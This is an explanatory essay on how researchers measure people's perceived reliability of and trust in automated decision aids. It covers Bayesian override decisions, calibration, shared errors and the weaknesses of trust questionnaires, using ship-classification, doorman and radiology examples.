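# Measuring perceived reliability of automated aids through ratings, numeric estimates and behavior

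## The aid's accuracy, the belief about it, trust and use

An *aid* is a system that offers a recommendation, classification or alert to a person who makes the final decision. For example, software outlines a suspicious patch on an X-ray, and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. A program labels a contact on a naval display as a fishing boat, and an operator accepts or changes the label. Aids make mistakes, so the person has to form a view of how often the aid is right. This view is the aid's *perceived reliability*. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they try to infer it from people's ratings of trust, their numerical estimates, and what they do with the advice.

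In a hypothetical shift, an operator classifies 100 ships with the help of an automated aid. Asked about the aid afterwards, the operator calls it "fairly trustworthy" and, when asked for a number, estimates that it is right 70% of the time. The operator's final answer matched the aid's on 85 of the ships, and later checks show that the aid labelled 80 correctly. Which of these is the operator's belief about the aid's accuracy?

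Only the 70% is in the form of an estimate of how often the operator thinks the aid is right. "Fairly trustworthy" contains no number, and one person might use it for an aid they think is right 70% of the time while another reserves it for one they think is right 95% of the time. The 80% is the aid's actual accuracy, which the operator may not know. The 85% is how often the operator's label matched the aid's. It is consistent with the 70%, because someone who knows nothing about a ship except the aid's label, and who thinks that label is more likely than any other, does best to accept it every time. Some of the 85 matches will also be ships that the operator would have labelled the same way alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on how people use AI advice, object to bare agreement counts partly because a match does not show whether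 the advice changed anything.

### Four things to keep apart

*Actual reliability* is how often the aid is right on a stated set of cases. In the example, it is 80% on those 100 ships. The same aid may do worse in fog or off another coast, so "80% accurate" is incomplete without a description of the cases tested.

*Perceived reliability* is the person's belief about how often the aid is right, or about how likely it is to be right on the next case. If a radiologist expects the software to be right on nine scans in ten, its perceived reliability is 90%, whatever its actual accuracy. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for the broader idea of trustworthiness, between how trustworthy a system is and how trustworthy people think it is. The two can differ in either direction. Engineers can improve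 the system, but people form their own impressions of it, often from little evidence.

*Trust* is an attitude. A nurse who feels comfortable relying on a monitor's alarm to signal when a patient needs help trusts the monitor, but may never have estimated what percentage of the time it is right.

*Dependence* is behavior. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) defines it as acting on a system's recommendation or using the automation. This includes both responding to an alert and doing nothing when no alert comes, which researchers often score separately. A driver who takes the exit that the navigation system suggests depends on the system for that turn, whatever the driver feels about it.

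Everett and colleagues point out that someone who says "I trust this AI" may mean that it performs well, that they would rely on it when unsure, that it is sincere or good in some way, or simply that they use it. Researchers also use the word for different things. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, distinguish the probability that a system will succeed at a task, the user's estimate of that probability, and the probability that the user would succeed by hand, but they call the user's estimate "trust". Patton objects that many studies take dependence as a measure of trust, as though the two were perfectly correlated. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "trust" in a study's title whether the researchers recorded a belief, a feeling or an action.

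### Trust as an attitude

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See give one of the most widely cited definitions of trust. They define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. The definition includes uncertainty and vulnerability because people don't need trust when the outcome is certain or nothing is at stake.

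Some earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, and one definition tied that expectation to the subjective probability of future events, which comes close to perceived reliability. Others had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and a few as the resulting behavior or state of risk. Lee and See organize these definitions with a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior. They treat trust as an attitude in this framework.

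Suppose the ship operator has seen the aid mislabel several small vessels and believes it is weak on them. This belief makes the operator wary, so the operator plans to check every small vessel by eye before accepting a label. Then traffic picks up, there is no time to check, and the operator accepts a dozen labels unchecked. The log records heavy dependence on the aid during the hour when the operator was most uneasy about it.

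Other factors also affect each link, so the links need to be distinguished. In Lee and See's model, workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation combine with trust to form the intention to use it. Time pressure and mistakes in setting up the system can then keep a person from acting on that intention. Lee and See write that "Trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance," using "reliance" for what Patton calls dependence. Use can also affect belief, because a person who avoids a system may see little of its performance and then have little reason to change their mind about it.

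Everett and colleagues describe a similar path from perceived trustworthiness to trust to trusting behavior, but call it "far from a rule". People may say they trust a system but not use it, or call it untrustworthy but follow its advice. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, consider these gaps unsurprising because trust is an attitude, dependence is a behavior, and different factors can affect each.

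Some philosophers argue that trust in a machine is a confusion, because genuine trust is a response to someone's good will or commitments. Software has neither, so they think people can at most rely on it. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things that can be trusted, rightly or not, and that this is enough to make the attitude worth studying. The dispute matters little for measuring beliefs about accuracy, because a trust questionnaire records an attitude rather than an estimate of how often the aid is right, even if that attitude rests on a mistake.

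### One belief, different trust, different use

Two radiologists use the same software, and both believe it is right on 80% of scans. One dislikes the company that made it because of how the company obtained the patient scans used for training. When asked how much they trust the software, this radiologist gives a lower rating than the other, although neither is confused and they agree about its accuracy.

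Lee and See's account can explain the difference. They list three bases of trust: performance (what the automation does, including its reliability), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, likewise describe purpose as the intentions behind the system. Dislike of the maker can lower trust through purpose without changing the estimate of performance. Everett and colleagues make a similar distinction between performance trust and moral trust, and observe that a system can be reliable and unethical at once. If "trust" means only the user's estimate of the success rate, as it does in Okamura and Yamada's usage, the two radiologists trust the software equally, and the term doesn't capture the plain difference between them.

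People who hold the same belief about an aid's accuracy may also use it differently. Suppose two operators both think the ship aid is right 70% of the time. One is new and gets about 60% of ships right unaided, while the other is a veteran who gets 90%. Going by those averages, when their own answer differs from the aid's, the newcomer has good reason to switch and the veteran has good reason not to. Okamura and Yamada base their framework on this comparison, with a person handing the task to the system when they think it is more likely to succeed than they are. The comparison depends on the skill the person believes they have, so a veteran who thinks they are less accurate than the aid will behave like the newcomer.

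The veteran and the newcomer think equally well of the aid. The newcomer defers to it, while the veteran disregards it because they have more confidence in working without it. An observer who had only the two logs might wrongly conclude that the veteran thinks less of the aid. Use can also differ from opinion for reasons unrelated to skill, as when operators have to use a system they distrust because the job offers no other way of working.

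### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between what a person believes about the aid's reliability and its actual reliability. The operator who said 70% of an aid that was right on 80% of the ships is ten points too low. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do and distrust when it falls short, and they connect overtrust with misuse of automation and distrust with its disuse. They give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which put the benefits at risk. An estimate can also be right on average but wrong in particular conditions. If an aid is right on 95% of ships in clear weather and 65% in fog, with equal numbers of each, an operator who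 says "80%" of every ship is exactly right overall but 15 points too low in clear weather and 15 too high in fog. This operator's judgment lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's judgment separates the levels of capability that an aid really has.

Lee and See, like Wischnewski and colleagues, write about calibrating *trust*, and Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph with trust on one axis and the automation's capability on the other. The graph illustrates the idea well, but using it for measurement requires both axes to have the same unit, and attitudes aren't measured in percent. We can't tell whether a 5 on a seven-point trust scale is too high for an aid that is right 80% of the time unless we first decide what a 5 should correspond to. A belief about how often the aid is right, however, can be compared directly with the aid's record.

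### Why an override cannot be judged without the belief

The belief matters most when a person goes against the aid, which is called an *override*. Suppose the aid labels a contact as a fishing boat, the operator enters "patrol vessel", and the contact was a fishing boat. The operator was wrong, but the decision may still have been reasonable given what the operator believed about the aid's accuracy.

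Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a decision should be judged by the information available at the time rather than by its outcome. For example, a person who takes an umbrella after seeing a weather forecast made the right decision, even if it stays dry, as long as taking it was the best choice given the forecast and the inconvenience of getting wet or carrying an umbrella. An experiment can therefore show that people are biased only if it gave them enough information to work out the best choice. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that had drawn conclusions about people's shortcomings, and found that only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

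Now give the operator two different histories. In one, the operator thought the aid had a 55% chance of being right about this contact and their own answer a 45% chance, and overrode it anyway. In the other, the operator thought the aid's chance was 30% and their own 70%. If either mistake would be equally costly, the first override was unreasonable on the operator's own view of things, and the second was reasonable. The keystroke and the outcome are identical, and nothing in the log distinguishes them. (How to get from an aid's general accuracy and the costs of error to the point where an override makes sense takes Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.)

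A reasonable override can still rest on a bad belief. If the aid is right on 90% of contacts like this one and the operator had seen figures showing this, then 30% was a poor estimate, even if the operator acted on it sensibly. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) base their analysis on separating the belief from the decision. Much research defines appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. They argue that this definition mixes up two difficulties: forming a correct belief about the probability that the AI is right, and choosing well given what one has seen.

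The remedies differ. Someone who underestimates the aid may only need to see its accuracy on cases it had not seen before. Someone who knows the aid's accuracy and still sticks to their own weaker answer may lack the motivation to process the information, and better incentives or a clearer display might help more. Guo and colleagues add that choosing whichever was less likely to be right, the person or the aid, matters little when their chances were about equal and a great deal when they were far apart, yet a simple tally of right and wrong choices counts both errors the same.

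All of this requires the researcher to know what the operator believed, and there are three usual ways to find out. A *trust rating* is an answer on a questionnaire or a single scale, and it expresses an attitude rather than a probability. A *percentage estimate* is the operator's own estimate of the aid's accuracy, from 0 to 100. Behavioral measures count how often the operator's final decisions match the aid's advice or go against it. To infer a belief from those counts, the researcher has to assume something about how the operator chooses.

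## The probability that an override decision needs

A doorman looks at a customer's face and is 78% sure that the customer is over 21. An aid that estimates age from a photograph then labels the customer "under 21". Whether the doorman should override the aid depends on how much evidence the label provides, and Bayes' rule combines that evidence with the doorman's own.

### The rule

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Being 78% sure that the customer is over 21 means odds of 0.78 to 0.22, or about 3.55 to 1.

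The strength of the aid's label is its *likelihood ratio*: how much more often the aid gives that label to people it fits than to people it doesn't fit. Suppose the aid is right 76% of the time, whatever the customer's age. It then labels 76% of people under 21 "under 21", along with 24% of people over 21, so the ratio is 0.76/0.24, or 3.17. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the label = own odds × likelihood ratio of the label.

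Here the label counts against the doorman's view, so the doorman divides by the ratio instead of multiplying. The resulting odds are 3.55/3.17, or 1.12 to 1, which is a 53% probability that the customer is over 21.

The decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) say that a doctor who suspects an illness should act if the odds of illness exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1, and the doctor should go with whichever is more probable, illness or no illness. By that standard, the doorman, at 53%, should override the aid.

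The rule is simple if the two mistakes are equally serious, the aid is equally accurate in both states, and its errors are independent of the person's, meaning that it is no more likely to be wrong on the cases that the person gets wrong. Let *q* be the person's confidence in their own answer and *r* the aid's accuracy. When the two disagree, the person should override the aid if *q*/(1 − *q*) is greater than *r*/(1 − *r*), which happens exactly when *q* is greater than *r*. Okamura and Yamada use this comparison for handing a task to a system.

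Before anyone compares their answers, the doorman has a 78% chance of being right and the aid has a 76% chance. If the answers disagree, only one of them can be right, and the doorman's chance falls to 53% and the aid's to 47%.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used a task that comes close to the three conditions. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time, and the researchers told them this figure. The researchers generated the aid's judgments from the true color plus random noise, without using the particular image, so its errors were unrelated to what made an image hard for a person. Under the simple rule, people should have overridden the aid only when they were more than 93% sure.

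The hit and false-alarm rates correspond to about 84% accuracy without the aid and 90% with it. People would have done better to accept the aid's answer every time, and better still to override it only on the few images where their own evidence was overwhelming. For someone with their unaided accuracy, the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement on this kind of task, give about 95% for that strategy. Bartlett and McCarley compared performance with seven models of how people might combine the two judgments. The model that came closest to people's accuracy assumes that they defer to the aid at random on 93% of trials, although it didn't fit their pattern of errors well. In *Leaving money on the table*, a later experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest.

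### One aid, several reliabilities

Real aids are rarely equally accurate in both states. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, used an aid like the doorman's. It labelled 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Labelled "over 21" | Labelled "under 21" | Total |
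|---|---|---|---|
| Really over 21 | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Really under 21 | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 90 | 70 | 160 |

The aid was right on 122 of the 160 faces, or 76%. It was right on 83% of the people over 21 (66 of 80) but 70% of the people under 21 (56 of 80). When it labeled a face "over 21", it was right 73% of the time (66 of 90), and when it labeled a face "under 21", it was right 80% of the time (56 of 70). Someone could reasonably call any of these five percentages the aid's reliability.

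To weigh an "under 21" label, the doorman needs to know how often the aid gives it to people under 21, which is 70%, and how often it gives it to people over 21, which is 17%. The ratio is 0.70/0.17, or about 4.1, rather than the 3.17 that the overall figure gave. The doorman's odds fall to 3.55/4.1, and the probability that the customer is over 21 is 46%. The doorman should now follow the aid. (The unrounded counts give a ratio of exactly 4 and a probability of 47%.)

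The overall figure failed because this aid favours the "over 21" label. It gives that label to 30% of people under 21, so the label's likelihood ratio is only 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8. The "under 21" label is rarer and stronger evidence, so an average of the two is too high for "over 21" and too low for "under 21".

For this aid the mistake is usually harmless. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it changes the decision on an "under 21" label only when the doorman's confidence is between 76% and 80%. It can matter far more when one state is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients and an AI that flags 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. This AI is right about 99% of the time, mostly because it rarely flags healthy people. Yet a patient it flags has only a 6.5%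 chance of having the disease.

Some evidence suggests that experts overlook such differences. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection, along with a diagnostic signal. The physicians who used the AI's prediction ignored that positive and negative predictions were not equally informative.

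The figures also depend on where the designers set the aid's threshold. The model behind the face-age aid produces a probability that the person is over 21, and the aid labels the face "over 21" when this is above 50%. Raising the cutoff to 60% would change some labels from "over 21" to "under 21". With the same model, the aid would then do at least as well on people under 21 and no better on people over 21. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that the best threshold for an automated alarm alone is generally not the best one for the alarm and its human operator together.

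The aid's accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. None of the 160 photographs showed anyone exactly 21. A doorman whose customers are mostly between 20 and 22 shouldn't expect the aid to be right on 83% of those over 21, because ages so close to 21 are harder to tell apart. Even within the original set, a face the model scored at 49% and one it scored at 2% both received the label "under 21", so the doorman can't tell from the label that their scores differed.

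### The person's own accuracy and the base rate

The doorman's 78% also has to be accurate, meaning that 78% of the faces that leave the doorman this sure belong to people over 21. If the true figure is 65%, the odds are only 1.86 to 1, and an "under 21" label with a ratio of 4 lowers the probability to 32%. An overconfident doorman will therefore override the aid too often, even with a perfect understanding of it.

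The figure also has to be for the particular face being judged. A doorman who is right on 65% of faces overall may be 95% sure about a customer with gray hair, and should then override the same label. The doorman also has to form the estimate before seeing the label. Otherwise the 78% may already include the aid's evidence, and applying the likelihood ratio would count that evidence twice.

The *base rate*, which is the share of people over 21 in the crowd, can also be counted twice. Suppose 80 of every 100 customers at this club are over 21. If the aid performs as it did in the experiment, it wrongly labels 14 of those 80 "under 21" and correctly labels 14 of the other 20 "under 21". Its "under 21" labels are now right only half the time, compared with 80% in the experiment. The likelihood ratio is still 4, because the aid's accuracy for each age group hasn't changed.

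If the doorman's 78% already accounts for the older crowd, he should still divide the odds by 4, which gives 47% and favors the aid. Overriding because 78% is higher than the 50% record of "under 21" labels at this club would count the older crowd twice, since it raised the first number and lowered the second.

Dividing the odds that a label is right by the odds of the state it names in the crowd removes the base rate from the label's record. At the club, the odds that an "under 21" label is right are 1 to 1, and the odds that a customer is under 21 are 1 to 4, so the ratio is 4. In an evenly split set of cases, the odds of the state are 1, so the ratio equals the odds that the label is right. The doorman can then keep the simple rule by comparing the 78% with the label's own record of 80% instead of the overall 76%.

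If the 78% came from the face alone, as though half the customers were over 21, the base rate still has to be applied once. The doorman's odds are then 3.55 × 4, or about 14 to 1, before the label and 3.55 to 1 after it, so the doorman should override. A researcher who records "78% sure" therefore also needs to know what share of the customers the person assumed were over 21. Kovach and colleagues told their participants that each person was either over or under 21, but not how many were in each group.

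### The costs of error

Suppose letting in someone under 21 is five times as bad for the club as turning away someone over 21. The doorman should admit a customer only if the odds of being over 21 exceed 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

Another customer arrives, and the doorman is 60% sure that this one is over 21. The aid labels the customer "over 21", and the ratio of about 2.8 for that label raises the probability to about 80%. This is still too low, so the doorman turns the customer away. The doorman has overridden a label that they think is very likely correct, so the override is not a sign of low perceived reliability.

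Researchers can separate a person's probability judgment from how they weigh the possible errors by asking for a probability and a decision on the same case. Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists how likely each condition was and whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The researchers could then estimate how bad the radiologists considered a missed case relative to a false alarm.

### Shared errors

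The remaining assumption is that the person and the aid make mistakes independently. But they often use the same evidence, so the same things can cause errors in both.

If an operator and an aid each correctly classify 80 of 100 ships as military or civilian, and their errors are independent, both are right on 64 ships and both are wrong on 4. They agree on 68 ships, and their shared answer is right 94% of the time. If fog misleads both, so that both are wrong on 12 ships but each still classifies 80 correctly, they agree on 84 ships, and their shared answer is right only 86% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, they would agree on all 100 ships and be right on 80, so the aid's agreement would add nothing.

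The effect is larger when the state is rare. In the disease example from Amin and colleagues, the doctor, like the AI, catches 70% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients. If the two err independently, a second flag raises the probability of disease from 6.5% to 83.1%. But suppose they tend to err on the same healthy patients, so that the AI flags 20% of the healthy patients whom the doctor wrongly flags, instead of 1%. If it still flags 70% of the sick patients whom the doctor flags, the likelihood ratio of its flag falls from 70 to 3.5, and the probability of disease after two flags is only about 20%.

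Disagreement can become *more* informative when the person and the aid tend to make the same errors. Suppose a beard makes young customers look older to both the doorman and the aid. Among bearded customers, the aid might label 40% of those under 21 and 5% of those over 21 as "under 21". That label then has a ratio of 0.40/0.05, or 8, twice the usual figure, because the aid gave it in spite of the beard. A doorman who was 78% sure that the customer was over 21 should drop to 31%. An "over 21" label on the same face has a ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and should raise his confidence to 85%, instead of the 91% given by the usual figures.

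Kovach and colleagues state that, in general, the correct ratio compares how often the aid gives the label in each state *among cases that look the same to this person*. Published accuracy figures average over all cases, so someone who knows the 83% and the 70% can calculate the right answer only by assuming independence.

People do seem to treat an aid's prediction as independent of their own evidence when it is not. Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that used the same images. In the model that best described their reported probabilities, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment and treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen. Agarwal and colleagues show that the AI would still have helped if radiologists had only underweighted it, but that ignoring the overlap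 can in some cases make a person's decisions worse than they would have been without the AI. Huang and colleagues also found that physicians neglected the overlap when they saw both the AI's prediction and a redundant signal.

The overlap between human and AI errors varies greatly between tasks. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on questions from a forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. Part of the higher correlation may come from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Asking the AI to argue against the obvious view lowered the correlation on the benchmark questions to 0.50. Byun and Wilder also analyzed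 the case where a person knows only that the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative. In that case, the more the errors overlap, the more accurate the AI has to be, or the less accurate the person, before the person can be sure of gaining by using it.

### What a measure has to supply

A measure of perceived reliability can be used in this calculation only if it is on a probability scale. The doorman's decision changed when the aid's figure rose from 76% to 80%, and odds of 3.55 can't be divided by a rating such as "fairly trustworthy". But the measure doesn't always have to be precise. If the two possible errors are equally bad, a doorman who is 60% sure should follow any contrary label with a ratio above 1.5, and one who is 95% sure should override any label with a ratio below 19. An estimate that the ratio is between 3 and 5 is enough for both of them, but not for someone who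 is 78% sure.

The measure also has to refer to the right class of cases. The answer to "How often is the aid right?" is an overall figure, which gives the likelihood ratio only if the aid is equally accurate in both states. For the doorman, a researcher would do better to ask, "Of 100 customers like this one who are under 21, how many would the aid label 'under 21'?" and then ask the same question about 100 who are over 21. A single question about how often "under 21" labels are right would also work if the researcher knows what share of customers the person believes to be under 21. The phrase "like this one" is meant to account for features that could mislead both the person and the aid, but people may find such a question hard to answer.

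Finally, the measure has to separate the person's belief about the aid from their confidence in themselves and from how bad they consider each error, which an override alone doesn't do. If a doorman considers both mistakes equally bad and lets in a customer whom the aid labelled "under 21", he must have put the label's ratio below about 3.5 if his own judgment made him 78% sure the customer was old enough, but could have put it as high as 18 if he was 95% sure.

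## Trust questionnaires and single ratings

Researchers usually measure trust in AI with a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject use one. A trust questionnaire is a list of statements, or *items*, that a person rates on a numbered scale. The researcher usually averages the ratings into a score.

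### What people rate

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the most widely used of these questionnaires in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Most researchers cite it from a 2000 journal article. The team started from words rather than from a theory of trust, collecting them from dictionaries, older questionnaires and people's own descriptions. They had 120 people rate how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs for similarity, and ten of these people did so with automated systems in mind. The researchers then grouped the words that people had judged to be alike and used the groups to write 12 statements about automated systems.

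Five of the statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system". People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The item closest to a question about accuracy is "The system is reliable", but it came from a group of words that included "honesty", "friendship" and "love". Expert reviewers for George Mason University's HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, object that the developers did not report how they turned words into statements. The reviewers also find it unclear whether the developers tested the statements.

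Madsen and Gregor (2000) wrote a longer questionnaire about computer systems that give advice. Its 25 items form five groups of five: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* lists all the items in full.

Despite its name, the "perceived reliability" group has no item on how often the system is right. One of its items, "The system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times", describes consistency. A program that labelled every ship a fishing boat would merit the top rating on this item, even though it would be right only about actual fishing boats. The other groups are further from accuracy, with items about understanding ("It is easy to follow what the system does") and liking ("I like using the system for decision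 making"). According to *Human Computer trust*, a short note on the scale from Aalto University, the emotional components are the strongest indicators of trust.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Handley and colleagues (2017) adapted three of Madsen and Gregor's groups of items to match the three bases of trust in Lee and See's account. The reliability items became a measure of *performance*, the understandability items a measure of *process*, and the faith items a measure of *purpose*. The faith items match purpose only loosely, because purpose concerns why the designers built the system and none of the original faith items mentions designers. A questionnaire by Körber (2019), which appears in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), has items about them, such as "The developers are trustworthy".

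One of the faith items is "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself". The answer depends on the person's own skill as well as on the system, so a novice and an expert with the same belief about an aid could give very different ratings.

Long questionnaires interrupt the task, so many researchers ask a single question and repeat it as the task goes on. Muir's 1989 questionnaire includes a suitable one, "Overall how much do you trust the system?", with answers from 1 to 10. Other researchers use a slider from 0 to 100. Its ends usually stand for "disagree" and "agree", so a 70 means fairly strong agreement that one can trust the aid, not that the aid is right 70% of the time.

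### Two scales, two answers

In 2024, researchers tested whether the Jian and Chancey scales measure the same thing. They pooled the ratings of 129 undergraduates, each from one of four flight-simulator experiments. The students did a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor the aircraft's systems, and rated the alarm on both scales.

The researchers used factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together and treats each group as the sign of one underlying attitude, or *factor*. Their analysis was multilevel, meaning that it separated differences between people from changes in the same person's ratings across trials.

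The Jian and Chancey scales were only weakly related. Jian's trust items predicted performance, process and purpose on the Chancey scale, with small to medium effects, but its distrust items predicted none of them. Within the Jian scale, distrust was a separate factor, not simply low trust.

The choice of scale also affected what the original experiments found. In one, students with three tasks gave the alarm higher trust ratings on the Jian scale than students with two, but the Chancey scale showed no difference. In another, a heavier task load changed trust ratings on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale. All four experiments used the same simple kind of alarm, which failed at random, so the relation between the scales could be stronger or weaker for other aids.

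### Adding trust and distrust together

Many researchers reverse the ratings of Jian's five distrust items, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 items into one trust score. This makes sense if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it is, because words more closely related to trust were less closely related to distrust (a correlation of about −0.95). That correlation across words shows that people understand "trust" and "distrust" as opposites in meaning, but it doesn't show whether a person who has used a particular system can feel some of both.

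Scharowski and colleagues tested whether ratings of trust and distrust in AI reflect one factor or two. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI behaved well in one video and failed in the other, where either the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing or the chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A model with a single factor fitted the ratings poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better but still missed two of the researchers' four criteria for a good fit, one of which is hard to meet with such a large sample. The researchers strongly advise against using a single overall score.

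McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors. They still averaged all 12 items and judged the scale fit for measuring trust in AI, because answers were highly consistent across the items overall. Both teams acknowledge that the second factor may come from the wording, since all the distrust items are negative statements and people tend to answer these differently.

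Close agreement between items is weak support for a single score, because a long questionnaire can show it even when it measures two distinct but related attitudes. People with very different experience of an aid can also get similar scores. Someone who has just met an aid, and has no reason to trust or distrust it, might answer "not at all" to all 12 statements, which gives an average of 3.5 after reversal. Someone who has seen the aid do very well in clear weather and very badly in fog has good grounds for both attitudes and might answer 6 to everything, which gives an average of 4.3. Anyone who gives the same answer to every item scores between 3.5 and 4.5. A middling score can therefore come from ignorance, mixed experience or a lukewarm opinion. Separate scores for trust and distrust would distinguish the two people described here, and they take no extra time to collect.

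### The effect of wording

The wording of a questionnaire can also shift everyone's ratings. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested the Jian scale for this in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (2019) and found evidence that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. The skew does limited harm to a comparison of two groups that fill in the same form, because it affects both. But it is a serious problem for anyone interpreting a score on its own, since part of a 5 may come from the wording.

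Researchers also often modify the questionnaires they borrow. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". As a result, two studies that report "Jian scores" may have used different questions. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the Trust in Automated Systems Scale* (2025) warns that modifying a scale in this way can easily undo its validation.

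### When the aid improves and trust falls

If a rating measured perceived reliability well, we might expect it to rise as an aid improves, at least if people can see the improvement. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had 98 people judge 300 images, each a patchwork of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49, after an aid recommended a color. For 53 people, the aid's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with each block of 50 images, from 50% in the first to 100% in the last. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50%. The researchers told everyone that the aid's accuracy might vary, but not how, and gave no feedback. After every ten images, people moved a slider to show how far they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system".

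Trust fell in both groups. In the group whose aid got worse, it fell after a delay. In the other group, it kept falling while the aid improved from chance level to perfect reliability.

Rittenberg and colleagues ran a second experiment with 49 new people, whose aid started at 70% reliable, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. A poor start seems to have lowered trust lastingly in the earlier group, and starting at 70% seems to have avoided this. But in the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the earlier group had trusted an aid that was no better than chance. Anyone who compared the two groups' ratings at that point would have ranked the aids in the wrong order.

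The falling ratings have two possible explanations, which the experiments can't distinguish. People may have noticed that the aid was improving but still held a grudge against it. Or they may not have noticed, which is plausible because the images were split almost evenly between the two categories and nobody told them the right answers. The ratings would reflect people's beliefs about the aid only in the second case, and those beliefs would be wrong. Asking for a percentage estimate alongside the slider rating would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

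The people whose aid improved from 50% also became more accurate, even as their trust fell. Their accuracy could have risen without any increase in reliance, because someone who accepts the aid's answer on a fixed share of the images will get more of them right as the aid improves.

### Why 5 out of 7 is not a probability

Ratings are *ordinal*, which means a 6 is higher than a 5, but the size of the difference is undefined. People also interpret the ends of the scale differently. An operator who has spent years with bad equipment may call an aid "extremely" reliable if it is right nine times in ten, while one who is used to instruments that almost never fail may find the same aid mediocre.

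Suppose that two operators rate the statement "The system is reliable", and that each has private cutoffs for the seven answers:

| Rating | First operator thinks the aid is right | Second operator thinks the aid is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | less than 50% of the time | less than 75% of the time |
| 4 | 50–55% | 75–85% |
| 5 | 55–70% | 85–95% |
| 6 | 70–85% | 95–99% |
| 7 | more than 85% | more than 99% |

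Both operators use the scale sensibly, always giving a higher rating when they think the aid is right more often. Yet they both answer 5 when the first thinks the aid is right 60% of the time and the second thinks it is right 90% of the time. The gap between ratings also differs, since moving from the middle of the range for a 5 to the middle of the range for a 6 takes an increase of 15 percentage points in the first operator's estimate and 7 in the second's.

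This matters when the operators have to make a decision. Suppose each is 75% sure that a ship is military, and the aid labels it civilian. If comparing their own confidence with the aid's accuracy is enough to decide, the first operator should override the aid and the second should follow it, even though both gave it the same rating.

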